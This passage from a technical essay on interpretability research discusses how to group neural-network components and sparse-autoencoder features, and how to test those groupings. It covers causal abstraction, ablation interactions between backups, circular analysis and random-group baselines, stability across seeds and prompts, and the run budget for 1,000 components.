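Roles can also change with the prompt. Patel and colleagues instruct their language model to decide how finely to group features based on the prompt. For the question about Dallas, it might give Texas its own group and merge the surrounding states into another. For a question about Tulsa, that merged group would mix Oklahoma, which is relevant, with states that aren't. A fixed set of groups will therefore fit some prompts badly, but if the features are regrouped for every prompt, the measured interactions are no longer between the same groups.

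### When a group can stand for one variable

The theory of *causal abstraction* deals with a more precise version of this problem, which is to determine when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one, for instance when a single variable can replace a whole group.

To match a functional role, a group needs more than a list of members. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) also sort the members' possible settings into classes and treat each class as one value of the group. In their example, a food scientist replaces grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein with total calories, counting 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. Nine grams of carbohydrate alone therefore has the same value as four grams of fat alone, 36 calories.

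This works only if settings with the same value have the same downstream effect. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the *abstract invariance condition*. Let *τ* convert a setting of all the components into group values, and let *f*<sub>G</sub> compute the settings of group *G*'s members from the components that feed into them. The condition is that if *τ*(*s*) = *τ*(*t*), then

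*τ*<sub>G</sub>(*f*<sub>G</sub>(*s*, *u*)) = *τ*<sub>G</sub>(*f*<sub>G</sub>(*t*, *u*))

for every group *G* and all background factors *u*. Two settings with the same group values may therefore have different effects on individual components, as long as the values of the groups downstream are the same.

Calories meet the condition if body weight depends on nothing else about the food. Total cholesterol does not meet it, because LDL cholesterol raises the rate of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type goes up.

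Now take a group of two backups, *a* and *b*, where the output is *a* OR *b*. Ablating only *a* leaves the output at 1. Whether the group can still stand for one variable depends on how we define its values:

| Rule for the group's value | Settings that share a value | Outputs | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On" if at least one is on | Both, only *a*, only *b* | 1, 1, 1 | Holds |
| "Ablated" if at least one is off | Only *a*, only *b*, neither | 1, 1, 0 | Fails |
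| The number that are on | Only *a*, only *b* | 1, 1 | Holds |
| The number that are on, when *b* can do only half the job | Only *a*, only *b* | 1, 0.5 | Fails |

Under the rule "at least one is on", ablating *a* doesn't change the group's value, so the rule correctly describes a backup. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a paper on the theory's use in mechanistic interpretability, makes a similar point with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson caused the bird to peck would be misleading, since scarlet would have worked too. Crediting the output to *a* would be just as misleading when *b* would have produced it anyway.

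A count can replace a group when its members are interchangeable. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives the example of voters whom political advertisements affect equally. A model of the election can replace each group of these voters with its total number of votes without losing anything.

Real groups may only approximately follow the rule "at least one is on". In the "an" group, removing any single neuron does almost no harm, but removing two particular neurons does some, and the rule treats these cases as the same. Overlapping roles cause a similar problem. If *a* also has a job that *b* can't do, having only *a* on has different effects elsewhere than having only *b* on.

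A researcher can avoid these difficulties by never ablating part of a group. *Causal Abstraction* allows some settings to have no group value, so the simple model doesn't have to predict what happens when only *a* is off. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) likewise lets researchers exclude interventions that the simple model can't represent. But if each group is either entirely on or entirely off, no two tested settings share a value, so on a single prompt the condition can't fail, even for a group of 50 random components. The condition tests a grouping only if the researcher also considers partial ablations or activations from different prompts.

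When the condition fails, Xia and Bareinboim treat the group's value as a distribution over the settings it could stand for. Suppose there are two cheap insurance plans, one with a 90% chance of having a claim approved and the other with a 10% chance. The effect of buying "a cheap plan" is an average over the two. If 80% of the cheap plans a company sells are the 90% kind, its customers have a 74% chance of approval. If only 20% are, the chance is 26%. In the same way, an average effect for "one backup missing" would depend on how often each backup was the missing one.

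Groups that span several layers can also affect each other in both directions. For example, a neuron in the "an" group in layer 2 might affect a neuron from another group in layer 8, which in turn affects an "an" neuron in layer 14. Xia and Bareinboim rule out such groups because their causal models can't contain loops. Later layers in a transformer use the outputs of earlier ones, so this rule probably excludes many groups that cover the same layers. Ablating these groups still gives a valid measurement, but a diagram with one-way arrows between them would be wrong.

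### Do statistical clusters have roles?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran an early test on image classifiers. They clustered neurons by the strength of the weights connecting them or by the correlation of their activity, ignoring signs in both cases. They then removed the members of each cluster one layer at a time (a "lesion") and measured how much accuracy fell. For comparison, they removed 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

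In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, unusually damaging clusters were more common than expected by chance, though sometimes only slightly. But the average cluster did more damage than a random set in only 7 of the 20, with averages ranging from about half to about one and a half times the damage of a random set. So the clustering found some important groups, but a typical cluster was not especially important. Some of the harmless clusters may have had backups elsewhere in the network, which this test could not detect.

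The researchers also looked for signs of specialisation. If a cluster helped to recognise particular classes of object, removing it should have hurt those classes much more than others. In every case, clusters were on average less specific to a class than random sets. To measure coherence, the researchers generated an image to activate a whole set of neurons as strongly as possible. Clusters reached higher activation than random sets in 16 of 20 cases. For clusters based on correlated activity, this follows partly from how they were formed, but clusters based on weights also did better in 8 of their 10 cases. Hod and colleagues recommend clustering to screen for groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group does.

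A drop in performance after ablating a group of components is limited evidence that the group has a particular functional role. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that an ablation can harm performance even if it misses many of the relevant components. It also argues that some neurons credited with language processing may just be outliers with very large activations.

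Shilov and colleagues address both concerns by testing whether a group is sufficient as well as necessary. On a given prompt, a group passes if three conditions hold, with divergence from the intact model's predictions as the measure:

- Removing the group gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers also gives at least 0.7.
- Removing those neurons but keeping the group gives at most 0.2.

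The "an" group passed on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of them ended in "an". The researchers then tested the reverse on 8,000 random prompts that end in "an". Removing six of the group's neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the group has a functional role. Most other groups the researchers inspected also had consistent effects.

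But these groups account for only a small part of what the model does. They explain the contribution of at least one layer on about a tenth of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on only 3.3%. The neurons were also grouped by their influence on the output, so the result doesn't show that clusters based on activity have roles. Only a few of Deng and colleagues' activity-based groups had significant causal effects for most pairs of concept and relation.

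*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) started from functional roles and looked for the neurons behind them. It identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, then replaced their activations while the model did another. Across six models, replacing the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Outlier neurons are an unlikely explanation, because replacing them would probably have disrupted every domain. Language models therefore have neurons specialised for broad functions, but this study doesn't show that clustering would find them.

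### Groups whose interactions share a sign

Geneticists have tried grouping genes by their interactions instead of their roles. They delete two genes and compare the organism's growth with the growth expected from the separate deletions. As in the two-switch formula, a negative interaction often means that the genes back each other up.

Segrè and colleagues (2005), in *Modular epistasis in yeast metabolism*, simulated gene deletions and grouped genes so that all interactions between any two groups had the same sign, which they called *monochromatic*. This keeps interactions between pairs of genes from canceling when they are added up across two groups. In a neural network, the same rule would put *b* and *c* in separate groups if one interacted positively with a third component and the other negatively, but a researcher would need to know those signs before grouping the components.

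Simulated groups with single-sign links tended to match functional modules, but measurements on real yeast are less encouraging. Michaut, Baryshnikova and colleagues (2011), in *Protein Complexes are Central in the Yeast Genetic Landscape*, used data on about 5.4 million pairs of genes to test known biological processes, such as DNA repair:

| | Tested | Monochromatic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions within a process | 566 | 50 | 8.8% |
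| Interactions between two processes | 511,671 | 1,386 | 0.27% |

Even the monochromatic links could contain both positive and negative interactions. One had 44 positive and 29 negative, and it qualified as monochromatic because 20 positive and 36 negative were expected by chance. Its interactions would still partly cancel when summed.

The simulation method may partly explain why the simulations gave different results. *Flux balance analysis with or without molecular crowding* found that this method fails to predict two thirds of the interactions observed in yeast. Michaut and colleagues also tested processes that biologists had already defined, rather than searching for the grouping with the most uniform signs. Their results show that grouping by function rarely produces single-sign groups, but other groupings still might.

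The main exception was protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together and work as a unit. When the researchers excluded all genes for proteins in complexes, 82% of the monochromatic processes and 98% of the monochromatic links lost that status. If neural networks are similar, single-sign links may be common only between small groups whose members work very closely together.

### Choosing groups for a purpose

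To explain a behaviour, it makes sense to group components that have both similar inputs and similar effects, because one label can then describe when the group acts and what it does. If the explanation is for a single prompt, the groups don't need to fit any other prompt.

To find backups, a researcher has to separate components that may be able to replace each other. One way is to divide a functional group in half at random and measure the interaction between the halves. Every division gives −1 if any one member is enough for the group's job, and 0 if one member does the whole job and the rest are idle. If only two members of a 50-member group are backups for each other, a random division separates them 51% of the time, and at least one of five random divisions does so 97% of the time.

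A stable total instead requires keeping components that can replace each other in the same group. In the circuit for "Mary", removing {*b*, *c*} loses the right answer whether *b*, *c* or both were supporting it. Keeping the pieces of a split SAE feature together has the same benefit.

A clustering tree can group *b* with *c* at one height and separate them at another, which no single partition can do. The researcher can measure a branch's total effect and then look for backups by ablating its two sub-branches separately and together.

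## How can a grouping be tested before its interactions are believed?

A clustering algorithm returns groups even if its data are noise, and an ablation experiment on those groups will still give results. Before trusting the results, a researcher needs to know whether new prompts or another reasonable grouping would give similar ones.

### Choosing and measuring on the same prompts

Suppose the pairwise interactions among 1,000 components average zero over all possible prompts but vary from prompt to prompt, so that each measured value has a typical error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 499,500 measured values will be about 0.47. Groups built from the pairs with the highest values would look synergistic on these prompts but not on new ones.

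Grouping features by activity causes a subtler bias. An algorithm is more likely to group two features that happen to be active together unusually often in the sample. SAE features can usually interact only on prompts where both are active, so in that sample, interactions inside groups will tend to look too strong and those between groups too weak.

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis, or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using brain scans of people judging pictures. They selected the points in one brain region whose activity differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement people were making with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure did equally well on random numbers,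 because they had selected the points using all the data, including the half used for testing. When they kept the selection independent of the test data, accuracy fell to about 75% for the type of object and to chance for the judgement.

Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this mistake. A researcher studying a neural network would make the same mistake by using every prompt to choose the components with the highest attribution scores, and only then setting some prompts aside for testing.

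Researchers should form the groups on one set of prompts and measure interactions on another. They should use the first set to make every choice that affects the groups, including which components to keep and where to cut the tree. If results on the second set lead them to change the groups, they should measure the new groups' interactions on a third set.

It also matters whether the researcher splits the prompts or the components. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, clustered random points that had no real clusters, and a standard test found differences between the clusters far too often. Clustering half of the points and assigning the others to the resulting clusters didn't help, because their own positions determined which cluster they joined. Splitting the components would have the same problem, but splitting the prompts avoids it because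 every component already has a group before the second set of prompts is used.

When there is no second data set, a test developed by Gao and colleagues can be used, which compares the observed difference only with data that would have produced the same clusters. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, instead split each observation into two independent parts, which requires assumptions about the noise distribution. Running more prompts to get a second data set is usually easier than using either method.

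### Comparing with random groups

Separate prompts remove the selection bias, but they don't show that the clusters are better than arbitrary groups. To test that, the clusters can be compared with random groups of the same sizes. Hod and colleagues used 19 random sets, so a cluster with no special importance had a one in 20 chance of ranking first. Among many clusters, some will rank first by luck, so the researchers combined the ranks across each network and corrected for the number of tests.

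To apply this to the interaction between two groups, the researcher removes two random groups, first separately and then together. Each pair takes three runs per prompt, so 19 random pairs take 57.

Interactions between clusters won't necessarily be stronger than interactions between random groups. A random partition into 20 groups of 50 puts 95% of component pairs in different groups, so it will usually separate components that back each other up. If the clustering has put these backups together, the random groups may have more negative interactions between them than the clusters do. The researcher should decide in advance which result would favour the clustering.

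The random groups should also resemble the clusters in ways already known to matter. Otherwise, clusters of important components could stand out only because most random components do very little. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies over a decade had a related problem, in which existing knowledge can be mistaken for a new discovery. Rubinov recommends testing proposed discoveries against models that already include what is known. For a neural network, that could mean matching components by layer, frequency of activity and individual effect, much as Gong and colleagues matched their random trios of heads by depth and damage.

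Beating random groups shows that the clustering has picked up some structure. Other clusterings might also pass, however, and give different interactions.

### Regrouping with other seeds, prompts and cuts

Repeating the clustering shows how much the groups depend on incidental choices, and it needs no ablations. The resulting partitions can be compared using adjusted mutual information, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for partitions that agree only by chance. The share of component pairs that two partitions both group together or both separate is misleading because it can be high by chance. For two random partitions of 1,000 components into 20 equal groups, it is about 91%, because both partitions separate most pairs.

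Small changes in the cut height don't change the groups if the cut falls well inside a wide gap between merges. In the earlier four-component example, average linkage gives the same two groups for any cut between 0.2 and 0.675.

To find merges that were nearly ties, Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, choose each merge at random, with a probability proportional to

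exp(−distance / *τ*)

where *τ* is a small fraction of the average distance between the current groups. Take the three backups whose correlations were 0.81 for *ab* and 0.80 for *bc*, and suppose that *ac* is 0.5. If *τ* is a tenth of the average distance, the algorithm merges *a* with *b* first in 58% of runs and *b* with *c* in 42%. Repeated runs would therefore reveal that the choice of which backup gets half the credit is almost arbitrary.

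Wu and colleagues also calculate a p-value for each merge, which can help decide where to cut the tree. Their calculation assumes independent, normally distributed data with equal variance. SAE activations are mostly zero and don't meet these assumptions, so the repeated runs are more useful here than the p-values.

The components can also change with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues split their model's weights into pieces more than once, matched each piece or component in one version with the most similar one in another, and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.32 for components clustered by description length and 0.28 for individual pieces, compared with 0.01 for pieces before training.

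Each piece has an input direction and an output direction, and the cosine similarity between two pieces is the similarity of their input directions multiplied by the similarity of their output directions. This makes high scores hard to reach. Taken separately, the directions scored 0.52 and 0.48. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output were still much more consistent, at 0.81. The figure of 0.32 also combines differences in the pieces with differences in how the algorithm merged them, so it doesn't measure the stability of the clustering alone.

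Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition and suggest it may have many equally faithful ones. If so, low agreement between two versions doesn't prove that either is wrong. But if the two versions give different interactions, a researcher can't present either set as a property of the network alone.

SAE features also vary with the seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. The features that rarely reappeared had little effect on predictions and often responded to superficial patterns, such as fragments of words. Together, though, these features covered a region of activation space that reappeared across SAEs.

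This result suggests comparing groups by the space their features span as well as by their members. But the region had roughly 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, so the result doesn't show that small feature families are reproducible. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting whether matched features have the same effect when ablated. The same test would work for matched groups.

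Small changes in wording can alter which features are active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five adjectives before a noun, in prompts such as "This is a yellow shovel." Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun alone became inactive, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. If features simply added up, the ones for "shovel" should have remained active on that word after "yellow" was added.

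Losing 40% of the active features breaks up about 64% of the pairs that were active together, so families formed from co-activation on plain nouns may fit slightly longer phrases badly. But Bolik and colleagues counted even weakly active features, and they did not measure how the lost features affected the output. Absorption by more specific features doesn't seem to explain the whole loss, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar trends. Repeating the clustering on a different set of phrasings would show whether the same families form.

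A grouping can be stable without being useful. For example, grouping components by layer produces the same groups every time, even when a function spans several layers.

### Splitting a group and measuring again

Splitting a group can reveal interactions that cancelled out. In the earlier network [*a* OR *b*] + [*c* AND *d*], the interaction between {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} is zero. Splitting {*a*, *c*} gives an interaction of −1 between *a* and {*b*, *d*} and +1 between *c* and {*b*, *d*}.

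When group *A* splits into halves *A*₁ and *A*₂, the interactions with another group *B* satisfy

interaction(*A*, *B*) = interaction(*A*₁, *B*) + interaction(*A*₂, *B*) + *change*

where *change* is the interaction between *A*₁ and *A*₂ with *B* off, minus their interaction with *B* on. If the two halves' interactions with *B* don't add up to the original value, the difference shows how strongly *B* affects the relationship between the halves. Calculating it takes no further runs.

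Splitting a group can also locate the source of an interaction. If a single member of a 50-component group is responsible, you can find it in at most six rounds by repeatedly halving the group and keeping the half that interacts with *B*. Each round takes four new runs per prompt.

A split that reveals no cancellation is weaker evidence than one that does. If two cancelling interactions involve different members of a group, one random halving separates them only about half the time. If both involve the same member, halving that group cannot separate them, so the researcher has to split the other group instead.

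### Fitting an additive model, then pairs

A table of pairwise interactions is a good summary only if pairs explain most of what happens when several groups are off. Ma and colleagues test this for SAE features by comparing two models fitted to their random ablations, one with a separate effect for each feature and one with terms for pairs as well. A model's residual is

residual = mean squared error of the best fit / variance of the output

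so it is 0 if the model explains everything and 1 if it does no better than always predicting the average. These are the exact values for some small circuits, with all combinations equally likely:

| Output is 1 if | Residual, additive model | Residual, with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| both of two components are on | 0.33 | 0 |
| at least one of two is on | 0.33 | 0 |
| all three of three are on | 0.57 | 0.14 |
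| at least one of three is on | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| at least two of three are on | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The residual shows when pairs are not enough, as in the last row, where adding them doesn't help at all. It doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

Ma and colleagues also tested how the residual depends on the choice of units. For each prompt, they replaced the contributions of 16 SAE features with 16 random mixtures of those contributions. The mixtures had the same total and spanned the same space, so only the way of dividing up the activation changed. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual of the additive model rose from 0.0218 to 0.1196.

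Drawing new combinations typically changed a prompt's residual by about 14%, far too little to explain that rise. The mixtures had a higher median residual in all 18 pairings of model and behaviour, but the difference was sometimes tiny. When Mistral compared numbers, the median rose from 0.0646 to 0.0656. SAE features are therefore better units than random mixtures for describing effects that add up, often by a wide margin. The experiment didn't test groups of features, but the same measure can compare groupings.

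A low residual doesn't prove that a grouping is good. The residual is always zero when every component is in one group, and it is also zero for the groups {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*} above, because their members' interactions cancel. The residual is most useful for checking whether pairwise measurements adequately summarize a grouping that has passed other tests.

The test also needs runs that weren't used to fit the model. With 20 groups, the pairwise model has 211 coefficients: a constant, 20 single effects and 190 pairs. It would perfectly fit the 211 runs used to measure those pairs, even if it couldn't predict any others. Ma and colleagues used 256 combinations to fit 137 coefficients and another 128 to test the predictions. Adding pairs improved the ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings when they used 256 combinations for fitting, but in only 9 when they used 160. At the same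 ratio of runs to coefficients, 20 groups would need about 590 runs for fitting and testing.

Switching each group off with 50% probability would remove about 500 of the 1,000 components in each run, which could stop the network from working. The researcher can keep more groups on, but the residual then applies only to those milder ablations.

### A budget for 1,000 components

Here is what these steps would cost for 1,000 components in 20 groups:

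| Step | New runs per prompt |
|---|---|
| Intact network, 20 single groups and 190 pairs | 211 |
| Splitting three groups in half | 120 |
| 19 random pairs of groups, as a baseline for one measured pair | 57 |
| Fitting and testing a pairwise model | about 590 |

Splitting three groups leaves 17 whole groups and six halves. The researcher has to remove each half alone (6 runs), each half with each whole group (102), and each pair of halves from different groups (12). The other three pairs are the original groups, whose removal the researcher has already measured.

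The total is about 980 runs per prompt, compared with about 500,000 to test every pair of components. If that is still too many, halving each group to look for backups takes two new runs per group, or 40 for all 20 groups.

The figure of 120 assumes the researcher splits the groups on the same prompts as before. If they choose the three groups because those had the strongest interactions, the selection problem returns, since the strongest measured values are probably too high. Testing the halves on new prompts avoids this but requires repeating the earlier measurements, which brings the total for that step to 277 runs per prompt.
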